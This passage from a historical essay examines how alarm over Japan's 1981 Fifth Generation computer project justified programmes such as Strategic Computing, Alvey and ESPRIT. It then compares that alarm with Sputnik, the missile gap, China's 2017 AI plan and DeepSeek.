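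McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among them. He also welcomed industry-funded research, such as the MCC consortium's. This view suited his interests as head of a university laboratory, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

The reviewers even disagreed about the size of the project that Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted. Weizenbaum read them as asking for something on the scale of the moon landing, whereas McCarthy praised their caution about what kind of project it should be. Garvey quotes Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own description, "a kind of space shuttle program". Both readings may be fair, because a proposal can ask for as much money as Apollo received without calling for such a rigid plan.

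Feigenbaum and McCorduck also made a military case for an American Fifth Generation project. They quoted a Pentagon official who offered to fund one if somebody could think of a good military use for it, and they promised that there were other compelling reasons. In the forty pages that followed, Weizenbaum found only military reasons, apart from the loss of a market. These included the value of precise weapons and the Pentagon's need to shape new technology to its own purposes. But Japan was an American ally, and if the armed forces needed intelligent weapons to use against the Soviet Union, they needed them regardless of MITI's conference in Tokyo.

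### The promises of 1958

Weizenbaum's best-known objection was that the Japanese ambitions now causing such alarm were old. In 1958 two leading American researchers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, wrote that machines "that think, that learn and that create" already existed, and that within "a visible future" these machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds. Weizenbaum concluded that if "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings, the Japanese had very little chance of full success.

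This counts against both the alarm and the proposed remedy, because if nobody knew how to build such machines, Japan was not about to have them and an American project with the same goals would fail too. But the failure of earlier promises is weak evidence that a new one will fail. McCarthy, who had been in the field since the 1950s, thought this round of publicity had more facts behind it than earlier ones, because expert systems had begun to work commercially.

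Weizenbaum also feared what would happen if the projects succeeded. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had described a "geriatric robot" that would listen to an old person's stories forever without getting bored. Weizenbaum found this horrifying, as he did the weapons. Such a robot could keep someone company without understanding the stories, so he could consistently believe that the machines would never think and that people would build them anyway. He wanted his readers to ask whether the country had any choices besides winning or losing.

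The argument that followed, in letters exchanged in December 1983, was disappointing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck teased Weizenbaum for failing to recognise the robot as an "obvious sendup", and he answered that perhaps the whole book was a joke. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said nothing about 1958 or the military case. Nor did they give a source for their claim that John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, had left a long published argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum had said he knew of no such document.

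### Did a threat replace a promise?

Garvey builds on Weizenbaum's comparison to argue that a threat could raise money for AI once promises had failed. In Garvey's account, Simon and Newell's forecasts helped AI win its first large military grants. By the time funders had stopped believing such forecasts, Feigenbaum had learned that Japan was planning a big project along the lines of his own expert systems. Funders who no longer expected AI to fulfill its promises might still pay to stop Japan from succeeding first.

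Several facts fit this account. Feigenbaum acknowledges that he wrote for people who controlled budgets. His laboratory also benefited. In 1976 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had considered building a computer, which they called HYDRA, out of many cheap Intel chips, but they did not pursue it because they already had enough computing power. The Japanese plan to combine AI with parallel machines revived the idea, and by about 1985 Strategic Computing was paying his group to work on it.

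The account also has weaknesses. Feigenbaum's ambitions for the field were older than the Japanese plan. He says he started the *Handbook* because only a handful of people in a few places worked on AI, and he wanted many more to join. He tried to attract them with an encyclopaedia aimed at readers of Scientific American, without invoking a foreign threat. AI's promises were also still persuasive in 1983. Industrial companies were investing large sums in Teknowledge at about this time, which they would hardly have done if nobody still believed in expert systems.

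Besides the geriatric robot, the book promises mechanical doctors, newspapers that learn what their readers like, and weapons with "zero probability of error". The warning depended on these promises, because a Japanese plan to build thinking machines would frighten only people who believed such machines were possible. The threat then gave funders a reason to pay for the promised technology soon.

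Forecasts about AI had also combined promise with warning from the beginning. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman complained that Simon and Newell's forecasts were not scientific writing. Garvey himself reports that Simon and Newell replied that they wanted to make intellectual leaders concern themselves with developments only ten years away. Their forecasts then added to the fear in the early 1960s that machines would take Americans' jobs. Fear of a foreign rival in AI was new in the 1980s.

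### Was Feigenbaum sincere?

Feigenbaum may have believed what he said. He had been thinking about parallel machines for AI for five years when he read a plan to build them, with a national laboratory and a director he admired. That background would have made the plan more credible to him than to most people. He could consistently praise the project in Tokyo and warn about it at home, since anyone who thought it excellent had reason to do both. His call in Tokyo for more international collaboration is harder to reconcile with his book, in which he and McCorduck warned against letting the technology "slip away to the Japanese".

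A researcher can profit from views that he sincerely holds. If he has spent his life on expert systems, he will probably think that they matter enormously, that a rival's investment in them is dangerous, and that his own government should spend more on them.

The main evidence about Feigenbaum's motives is the interviews he gave in June 2007, almost twenty-six years after the Tokyo conference. Memories that old are fairly good evidence of events such as a senator's visit or a lecture tour, which a researcher can check against diaries and letters. They are less reliable on figures. Feigenbaum recalled the Japanese budget as about a billion dollars, more than twice what Ishikawa calculated.

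Feigenbaum's recollections are even weaker as evidence about causes. The interviewer, fellow AI researcher Nils Nilsson, asked whether the book had helped to get Strategic Computing started, and Feigenbaum answered that it had "a huge influence". The question was leading, and he had a reputation to protect. In the same passage he criticised a historian of the programme for having an agenda. He was more modest about the MCC consortium, saying he couldn't take credit for all the activity that led to it.

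His most useful remark about motive is that he was writing for people who would have to fund AI. People tend to leave out facts that make them look calculating, so the remark deserves some trust, though by 2007 he may have seen nothing embarrassing in it. It shows that he wanted his readers to spend money, but not whether he exaggerated to persuade them. His account, given in old age, also can't establish what he feared in 1981, even if he was trying to be honest.

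Documents from 1981 and 1982 could be better evidence of whether he was sincere, especially those in which he had nothing to gain. If he privately told Japanese colleagues that their project might overtake the Americans, he was probably sincere, because they had no American money to give him. If he told friends that the project would come to little while warning lecture audiences about it, Garvey is right.

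In their reply to Weizenbaum, Feigenbaum and McCorduck insisted that they shared credit and blame for the book equally. McCorduck was a writer who ran no AI laboratory, so a shortage of DARPA grants cannot explain why she put her name to the warning, but she did have a reason to make it exciting. Feigenbaum remembered reading somewhere that "it's okay to be wrong as long as you're not boring", and he credited her with making sure that they weren't boring.

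## What the alarm paid for: programmes and budgets

Governments and companies spent heavily on computing research in the years after the Tokyo conference. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe the American effort using interviews with DARPA's managers and internal papers. DARPA commissioned their history, argued with them over who would control its findings, and withdrew its funding before they had finished. They never got full access to the agency's files, and found better documents in former employees' garages and attics.

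The main responses outside Japan were these:

| Response | Sponsor | Money | Dates | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, a joint research company | American computer and chip firms | About $300 million over eight years | Planned from early 1982, formed January 1983, opened September 1983 | Competition from Japan's joint research |
| Alvey Programme | British government and firms | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | 1983–88 | Japan's plan and the weakness of British industry |
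| ESPRIT | European Community and firms | 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting unit), half of it public | Pilot 1983, first phase 1984–88 | Dependence on American and Japanese technology |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | About $600 million planned over five years, $1 billion spent in all | 1983–93 | Military need, and in an early draft Japan |
| Antitrust relief for joint research | US Congress | None | 1984 | Letting American firms cooperate as Japanese firms did |

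### Plans older than the alarm

A foreign announcement can matter to a programme in different degrees. It caused the programme if nobody would have started one otherwise. It enlarged or hastened the programme if the sponsors would otherwise have spent less or started later. It only justified the programme if the sponsors cited it but would have done the same without it.

MCC began early in 1982, when William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, invited eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. The companies had formed the consortium by January 1983, and the press took up Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book only that summer, so the book can't have caused MCC. The Japanese announcement did play a part, through Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He recalled that when he learned of the Fifth Generation plan he "got on the horn and started screaming",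 and wrote to the presidents of computer companies. Roland and Shiman treat Norris's meeting as partly a response to Dertouzos.

The companies also had older reasons to cooperate. Japanese firms were taking over the market for memory chips. In 1979 the Defense Department had started a programme of about 320 million dollars to improve military chips, and in 1982 forty companies founded a cooperative to pay for university research on semiconductors. MCC chose to work on computer-aided design, computer architecture, software and chip packaging. Its founders seem to have been responding more to Japanese industry in general than to ICOT's work on logic programming. The Fifth Generation announcement probably led them to start MCC sooner, but a similar venture was likely without it.

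Competitors doing joint research risk antitrust suits, and IBM and AT&T, both recently investigated by the Justice Department, declined to join MCC. In 1984 Congress limited the damages against joint research ventures to a third of the usual level. MCC had already opened without this protection. Later ventures may have benefited more, since over 173 had registered by 1991.

Britain's Alvey Programme was the closest thing to a direct result of the Japanese announcement. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, and in 1982 the government asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to propose a national programme. The committee reported that autumn and ministers approved the money in 1983. British computer firms had been struggling for years, so the government might have helped them anyway, but the Japanese announcement strongly influenced when and how it did.

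ESPRIT's roots go back to 1979, when the European Commission put a paper on information technology to the Community's heads of government. Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, then brought together the heads of twelve large electronics companies to plan joint research. These executives worried about American firms, above all IBM, as well as Japanese ones. Ministers approved the main phase in February 1984, by which time they could point to new programmes in Japan, Britain and the United States. The Fifth Generation project may have helped the ministers agree, but it didn't prompt the original planning.

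Strategic Computing also had a domestic origin. Robert Kahn, one of the designers of the Internet's basic protocols, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow. He believed that the country that led in computing would lead the world. He also thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for large advances if someone made up for the cuts of the 1970s. According to Roland and Shiman, Japan became a third reason only in 1981. By 1982 Kahn had already raised his office's budget to 82 million dollars a year. The researchers who stood to gain saw him as their representative in Washington, and Allen Newell boasted that the people who ran Kahn's office "were ourselves".

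### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in July 1981, under a president who was raising the defence budget. He asked his staff for new ideas, and Kahn suggested a large computing programme that autumn, just as MITI was announcing its own. Kahn finished the first written version of his proposal in September 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out. The book therefore can't have started Strategic Computing, though Feigenbaum later claimed it had influence.

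DARPA changed its stated reason for the plan over successive drafts. The last draft, *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983.

| Draft | Rival given as the reason | Sum requested | AI topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan | $648–730 million over six years | 16 |
| May 1983 | Soviet Union | $689 million for a first phase | 12 |
| October 1983 | None named in the executive summary, which speaks of "larger forces" | About $600 million over five years | 4 |

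In the first draft, Kahn used Japan to justify the size of the budget. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". But the budget hardly changed when DARPA stopped naming Japan. It works out to 108 to 122 million dollars a year in the first draft and about 120 million in the last. Kahn seems to have decided roughly how much he needed and then looked for the best argument for it.

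Cooper had privately sounded out members of Congress, who were friendly but told him he would need a clear and forceful proposal to get several hundred million dollars. He therefore wanted Kahn to promise specific military products by specific dates. Kahn replied that nobody can schedule discoveries, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan. Her version put military applications first.

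Congress still cared most about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He recommended that DARPA spend substantially more than the 50 million dollars Cooper wanted for the first year. Battista's evidence was what Japanese firms had done to American carmakers and were doing to chipmakers, which has little to do with whether ICOT could build an intelligent machine. Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee and suggested DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. Roland and Shiman conclude that the Fifth Generation worried Congress more than it worried the Reagan administration or computer scientists, and that competition with Japan was the most effective argument for the programme in Congress. President Reagan signed the appropriation in December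 1983.

Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for this argument. If he remembered correctly, this was threat inflation, because his own assessment did not support the danger he presented. He was speaking with hindsight, but the drafts give his account some support, because an official who really feared Japan would probably not have replaced it with the Soviet Union in the middle of the campaign.

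In January 1983, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, also asked a panel of outside experts to find the best military uses of the new computers. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), the panel called the competition with Japan important but noted that it was "not charged" to study it. The panel found seven promising uses, from aids for pilots to supply planning, and strongly endorsed the three problems that DARPA had chosen to drive its research. Evidently, people could support Strategic Computing on military grounds alone.

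The panel was not very independent, however. DARPA paid for the study, and a DARPA manager served as executive secretary. The chairman, Joshua Lederberg, had once considered building a computer with Feigenbaum, who was one of the experts who briefed the panel. Two members still dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer line, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for them. Robert Everett, president of the research corporation MITRE, thought the military needed to understand its own problems better before it bought more computing power.

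The Japanese project clearly helped to justify Strategic Computing but did not cause it, since Kahn had wanted the money for years and the defence budget was growing. It may also have made the programme larger, because legislators less afraid of Japan might have granted less than DARPA asked for. This is hard to prove, since DARPA asked for much the same sum under every justification. Roland and Shiman consider it futile to guess what would have happened without Japan. They are right that no budget file can settle the question, but the order of events makes some answers much more likely than others.

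### Why DARPA chose a vehicle, a cockpit and a fleet

The October plan named three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA listed its criteria for choosing them, none of which concerned Japan. A project had to be useful in realistic combat and hard enough to force progress in AI without being hopeless. It had to test the technology at full scale, because programs that work on small laboratory problems often fail on large ones. DARPA also wanted to borrow equipment and staff from existing military programmes, and to involve the army, the navy and the air force. Kahn's May draft had proposed an underwater vehicle, and changing it to a land vehicle gave the army a project.

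Each project was supposed to advance a different kind of AI. The vehicle needed computer vision, the pilot's assistant needed speech recognition, and the naval system needed to understand written English. All three needed expert systems. The planners imagined the vehicle as a scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They estimated that its expert system would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second.

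The Defense Science Board panel described a similar gap between laboratory and battlefield. An expert system might have 100 rules and a day to respond in a laboratory demonstration, but in a life-or-death situation it might need 10,000 rules and have one second. The panel also warned that writing the rules could cost more than everything else combined, since somebody first has to understand the human behaviour the rules are meant to imitate, which faster chips wouldn't make easier.

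These projects took only a small part of the early money. For 1984 DARPA planned to spend 6 million dollars on them, 26 million on chips, computer designs and AI, and 16 million on shared machines, networks and other services for researchers, with 2 million for support. The contracts that DARPA signed that year came to 49.1 million dollars, divided as follows:

| Area | Share of 1984 money |
|---|---|
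| Microelectronics | 29.8% |
| Shared services for researchers | 23.4% |
| Computer architecture | 19.1% |
| Military applications | 14.7% |
| AI | 13.0% |

AI received the smallest share of the money, about 6.4 million dollars, in a programme that Congress had approved largely out of fear of Japanese AI. Most of the microelectronics money went to production lines for chips made of gallium arsenide, a material that resists the electromagnetic effects of a nuclear explosion better than silicon. According to Roland and Shiman, this was because the chip projects were ready to spend money, while the AI projects still needed preliminary studies. DARPA intended to spend much more on applications later.

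DARPA did not copy the Japanese research agenda. Kahn's May draft had included logic machines that would reach 100 million inferences a second by 1990, the bottom of ICOT's target range. By October DARPA had narrowed its list of computer designs and no longer gave logic machines their own heading. It had also cut its AI list to vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, and left neural networks to others.

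At first almost everyone in American computer science gained, because the new money came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. Universities received 43 per cent of the 1984 money and industry 48 per cent. Young companies such as Thinking Machines and Teknowledge won contracts, as did the aerospace firm Martin Marietta, which had no experience of this kind of research. By late 1987 DARPA was supporting 153 projects at 91 institutions. A year later it estimated that the programme had helped 100 students earn doctorates in computer science. This was probably the programme's most direct response to the complaint, shared by the Defense Science Board panel, that very few American universities had a first-rate AI group.

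### What the projects achieved

The autonomous vehicle suffered from its public demonstrations. Martin Marietta's engineers had to show progress every year, so they bought existing techniques that would work in the demonstrations and avoided riskier ideas from the university laboratories, whose research the vehicle was supposed to advance. At the 1987 demonstration, the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8. That summer it had also driven itself across rough country on a route it had chosen, avoiding gullies and bushes, which no autonomous vehicle had done before.

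The army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer complained that something so big, slow and white would be an easy target. The day after the 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told them it was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining goals and ended the project in 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

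The naval project did better, largely because the navy wanted it. Engineers installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii in 1986, and naval staff used it while the developers improved it. One of its expert systems kept track of which ships were ready for which tasks. By 1987 the navy was using it routinely, and it did in ninety minutes what had taken the staff about fifteen hours. The project succeeded in a narrow field, but it was far from the general machine intelligence that DARPA had advertised.

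Work on the pilot's assistant went more slowly. DARPA did not choose the two teams of contractors until 1986, and in late 1987 they were still preparing for their first major demonstration.

Some of the underlying research progressed steadily. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a program that recognised continuous speech from any speaker, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and 95 per cent accuracy. It took ten times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it, while Kahn had hoped for a 10,000-word vocabulary in real time. Parallel computers advanced furthest. Thinking Machines' second model contained about 65,000 simple processors, and by 1988 it could sustain between 2 and 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems.

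By the end of the decade DARPA's managers had turned to fast general-purpose machines, which they called high performance computing. Roland and Shiman write that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised". DARPA closed it quietly in June 1993, and its directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress.

### Was money raised on fear less stable?

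DARPA got much less for Strategic Computing in the first five years than it had planned:

| Fiscal year | Planned, $ million | Received, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 50 | 49 |
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The total comes to about 455 million dollars, nearly a quarter below the plan. The 1986 figure leaves out 12 million dollars that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

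The shortfall came while fear of Japan was still strong, so waning interest in Congress doesn't explain it well. In 1985 the main cause was a transfer of the gallium arsenide work and some other projects to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. That December Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit, and DARPA's research offices then lost 27 per cent of their money on average. As late as 1987, Congress agreed to fund Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, to win back markets from Japanese firms.

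Between January and July 1986, Strategic Computing funding in DARPA's computing offices, which had been raised by warning about Japan, fell from 123.5 to 83.4 million dollars, or 32 per cent. The same offices' other funding fell from 121 to 86 million, or 29 per cent. The money raised on fear was therefore cut only slightly more than ordinary research money. This comparison covers one round of cuts in one agency, but the budget figures don't allow a better-controlled one.

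Reagan exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative from the cuts, although it was a response to fear of the Soviet Union. DARPA's leaders also found $40 million in 1987 for a project to keep American tanks ahead of Soviet ones. Funding motivated by fear can evidently be very secure if powerful people still want the project. But Strategic Computing had lost its patrons by 1986, because Cooper, Kahn and Conway had left DARPA in 1985.

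AI research suffered a second fall in funding, for a different reason. DARPA's AI and robotics budget dropped from 47 million dollars in 1987 to less than 31 million in 1989, even though Strategic Computing as a whole had recovered somewhat. This was part of a wider collapse in AI funding and sales at the end of the 1980s, which AI researchers call an "AI winter". Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, made the cut. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He thought AI was possible in principle, but that its current methods worked only on small problems and more money would not produce the missing ideas.

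Schwartz made cuts, but he raised funding for speech recognition, where researchers could show measured progress, and for Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle. He was hardest on expert systems, Feigenbaum's own field. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon felt he had made up his mind before he visited them, and one said they would have got an "F" whatever they did.

The way Cooper had sold the programme may have contributed to this second fall. Schwartz saw Strategic Computing as an optimistic idea that DARPA had sold to Congress during a panic about Japan, and this may have made him less patient with it. Cooper had also won the money by promising military products by set dates, which made the research look worse than it would have as basic science. But Schwartz's technical objections didn't depend on how the programme was sold. Brooks had raised similar doubts in 1984, before most of the money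 was spent.

Britain did not fund a successor to Alvey on a comparable scale, whereas the European Community renewed ESPRIT in 1988 with about twice as much money. Alvey owed more to the Japanese announcement than ESPRIT did, which is consistent with the idea that alarm produces short-lived funding. But ESPRIT also had the backing of twelve large companies and several governments, which could explain its survival just as well.

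### What lasted

Several of the most durable results came from work that began before the alarm. In 1979 Kahn started MOSIS, a service that lets researchers send a chip design over a computer network and receive the finished chip some weeks later. It grew out of a design method that Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology developed and Conway helped turn into a textbook and a course. Strategic Computing later paid for part of MOSIS, so the race helped expand a service it had not inspired. Kahn's work with Vinton Cerf on the Internet's protocols in the 1970s was not a response to Japan either.

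Strategic Computing paid for some lasting software. Carnegie Mellon's Mach, an operating system for computers with many processors, influenced commercial systems, and Apple's operating systems still contain code descended from it. The programme's hardware was less successful. The computer manufacturer Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after critics in Congress had accused DARPA of favouring it over other manufacturers.

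DARPA's planners, like ICOT's, paid little attention to personal computers, although the Apple II had gone on sale in 1977. Companies competing in that market soon spent far more on research than the billion dollars that went to Strategic Computing. Carnegie Mellon kept improving its self-driving vehicles after DARPA had given up on Martin Marietta's. The third, a faculty member's Honda, ran on an ordinary notebook computer that Strategic Computing had not helped develop.

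## Other alarms compared: Sputnik, the missile gap, China's 2017 plan and DeepSeek

Garvey treats the Fifth Generation episode as a forerunner of the present rivalry because both set the United States against a rising Asian economic power. But some of what happened after 1981 may have been specific to Japan, and comparing the episode with four other alarms helps show which parts.

| Alarm | Trigger | Main interpreters | Feared gap | Gap as later measured | Money or law that followed |
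|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | A published ten-year plan | Computer scientists, then journalists and Congress | Japanese dominance of computing in the 1990s | Fast machines with almost no users | Alvey, Strategic Computing, antitrust relief |
| Sputnik, 1957 | A satellite in orbit | Senators, scientists and journalists | Soviet lead in rockets, science and schooling | Four months in satellites, some years in heavy rockets | ARPA, NASA, National Defense Education Act |
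| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet missile tests and boasts | Intelligence agencies, columnists, Senator Kennedy | Up to 1,000 Soviet missiles by 1961 | 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the American total | Faster Minuteman and Polaris programmes |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | A published plan with targets for 2030 | Defence analysts, executives, a national commission | Chinese leadership in AI | Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind since 2023 | More military AI money, chip subsidies, export controls |
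| DeepSeek, 2025 | A cheap model that anyone could download | Investors, executives and officials | The end of the American lead | Mostly 4 to 10 months in 2026 | No major law, but new arguments for deregulation and over chip exports |

### Sputnik

In August 1955, a few days after the United States announced that it would launch a satellite, Soviet scientists announced that their country would too. Hardly any Americans worried about it. The alarm began on 4 October 1957, when Sputnik went into orbit. A month later the Soviet Union launched a half-ton satellite with a dog on board, and in December an American rocket carrying a tiny satellite exploded on its launch pad.

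President Eisenhower, who had seen secret photographs of Soviet rocket sites, told reporters that Sputnik raised his apprehensions "not one iota". Others persuaded the public to take it more seriously. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings in November, and the physicist Edward Teller compared the setback to Pearl Harbor.

The United States launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The army probably could have launched one in 1956 if the Pentagon had let it put a live final stage on one of its test rockets. But the fear had a sound basis, because the Soviet Union did lead in large rockets. It flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before an American one flew its full range, and for several years it could lift much heavier loads into space. The fear soon spread, however, to subjects on which a satellite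 was weak evidence, such as school mathematics.

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later added "Defense" to its name and ran Strategic Computing, in February 1958. Sputnik can almost be called its cause, because the new defence secretary proposed the agency only weeks after the launch. ARPA at first managed military space projects, but within two years most of them had moved to NASA and the armed services. Its computing office, which dates from 1962, paid for much of early American AI, so the Sputnik alarm led to AI research that nobody had in mind in 1957.

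The National Defense Education Act, passed in September 1958, provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Its sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal aid for education long before Sputnik, but opponents feared federal control of schools. Stewart McClure, a Senate aide, later claimed credit for putting "defense" into the name. He called it a "God-awful title" but said it worked because nobody could attack it.

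Supporters of more science education also cited a figure that the historian David Kaiser, in *The Physics of Spin* (2006), traces to Nicholas DeWitt, a Harvard researcher who had studied Soviet statistics in the mid-1950s. DeWitt found that Soviet institutions were graduating two to three times as many people a year in engineering and applied science as American ones. He warned that the two systems were hard to compare because many Soviet students took correspondence courses and many trained for very narrow jobs. Journalists, politicians and some physicists repeated the ratio without his warning, and often as if it applied to scientists in general.

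American physics departments grew very fast with the resulting money. Kaiser compares the growth to a speculative bubble, in which hype kept people from checking the original figures. The bubble burst around 1970, when military budgets fell. At one meeting of the physicists' job placement service in 1971, 1,053 applicants competed for 53 jobs. The misreading of DeWitt's ratio had helped persuade people that the country could never have too many physicists, but the Vietnam War and a recession also contributed to the crash.

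### The missile gap

Sputnik's rocket could carry a nuclear warhead, and Americans began to ask how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have. In late 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 in the early 1960s. The columnist Joseph Alsop published his own forecast in August 1958, and Senator John F. Kennedy raised the issue in a speech two weeks later.

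| Year | Soviet missiles (Alsop) | American missiles (Alsop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 100 | 0 |
| 1960 | 500 | 30 |
| 1961 | 1,000 | 70 |

American spy satellites began to return film in August 1960, but in June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, put the number higher, while the army and navy thought there were only a few. By September analysts had enough photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, and later research suggests that about four were ready for use. The missile gap favoured the United States, which already had several dozen long-range missiles on land and more in submarines.

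Much of the early error was honest. Analysts knew the Soviet Union had a working missile but could photograph only part of the country, and they assumed the Soviets would build more as fast as possible. Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. By Kaufmann's standard, a forecast of 500 missiles was not threat inflation in 1957, because disinterested experts found it plausible, but repeating it in late 1961 with access to the photographs would have been.

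Better estimates of Soviet missiles did little to reduce American spending. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in the spring of 1961 and continued the build-up after the September estimate. Even without a missile gap, his administration had other reasons to keep building, including the crisis over Berlin and pressure from the air force. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the 1960s catching up.

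Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to this period. He sees two barely controlled AI races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and argues for a détente based on arms control. The comparison offers some hope, since Washington and Moscow later limited their arsenals. But they could count each other's missiles by satellite, which isn't possible with unreleased AI models.

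### China's 2017 plan and the American commission

In July 2017 China's State Council published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030. The plan also covered education, law, ethics, and the sharing of technology between civilian and military users. It described AI as a new focus of international competition but included no central budget. Ministries and local governments had to turn the targets into projects.

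American readers focused on the plan's 2030 target. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to China from this plan. It cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS that compared the contest to the space race. The researcher Jeffrey Ding reached a less alarming conclusion in 2018, in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. He scored countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. The scores depend on how he weighted each measure, but they were public evidence in 2018 that China was a long way from its target.

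Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired it, and the publication Transformer describes it as "stacked with industry insiders". In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, more federal research and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

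The Pentagon's AI request rose from about 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what a fivefold increase would have brought. In 2022 Congress also approved about 52 billion dollars for the American chip industry, a measure the commission had supported. Fear of China was one reason for the law, and a worldwide chip shortage that had stopped car factories was another.

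Transformer's main objection to the alarm is that Beijing does not seem to be trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as people at most mental work). China's more recent AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI. MITI's planners also justified the Fifth Generation partly by an ageing population. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. The evidence is good on what Beijing has done so far, but Transformer's article argues for one side, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. Beijing could also change its mind if AI proves more powerful than it expected.

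### The alarm in China

The Chinese plan was partly a response to a foreign advance. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one, in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities stopped the live broadcasts. The State Council issued its plan two months later. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

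Chinese scientists had been proposing a national AI strategy since before the Wuzhen match, and officials don't write one in two months, so the match can't have caused the plan. Chinese planners also studied the AI strategy that the Obama administration published in October 2016. AlphaGo, built by a British laboratory owned by an American company, probably made the plan more urgent and easier to approve. If so, it helped start an exchange in which each country took the other's progress as a reason to spend more.

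Chinese fears had a firmer basis after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Transformer, it did so partly because officials had come to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The American government was now trying to hold a rival back, which it had not done to ICOT. Beijing responded by putting more money into domestic chips, including a state fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it in order to protect the domestic chip industry.

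Chinese engineers also describe themselves as caught in a race. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to overtake him at his speciality within a year, but saw no point in slowing down, because other companies would go ahead anyway and he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also compared Anthropic's possible control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Online readers mostly agreed with him. The post is one man's opinion, and he named American companies as rivals rather than the American state, but he reasons the same way as Americans who say they can't slow down because of China.

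### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It rivalled the best American models on many tests, and anyone could download it for free. Commentators were most struck by the claim that the company had trained it for about six million dollars.

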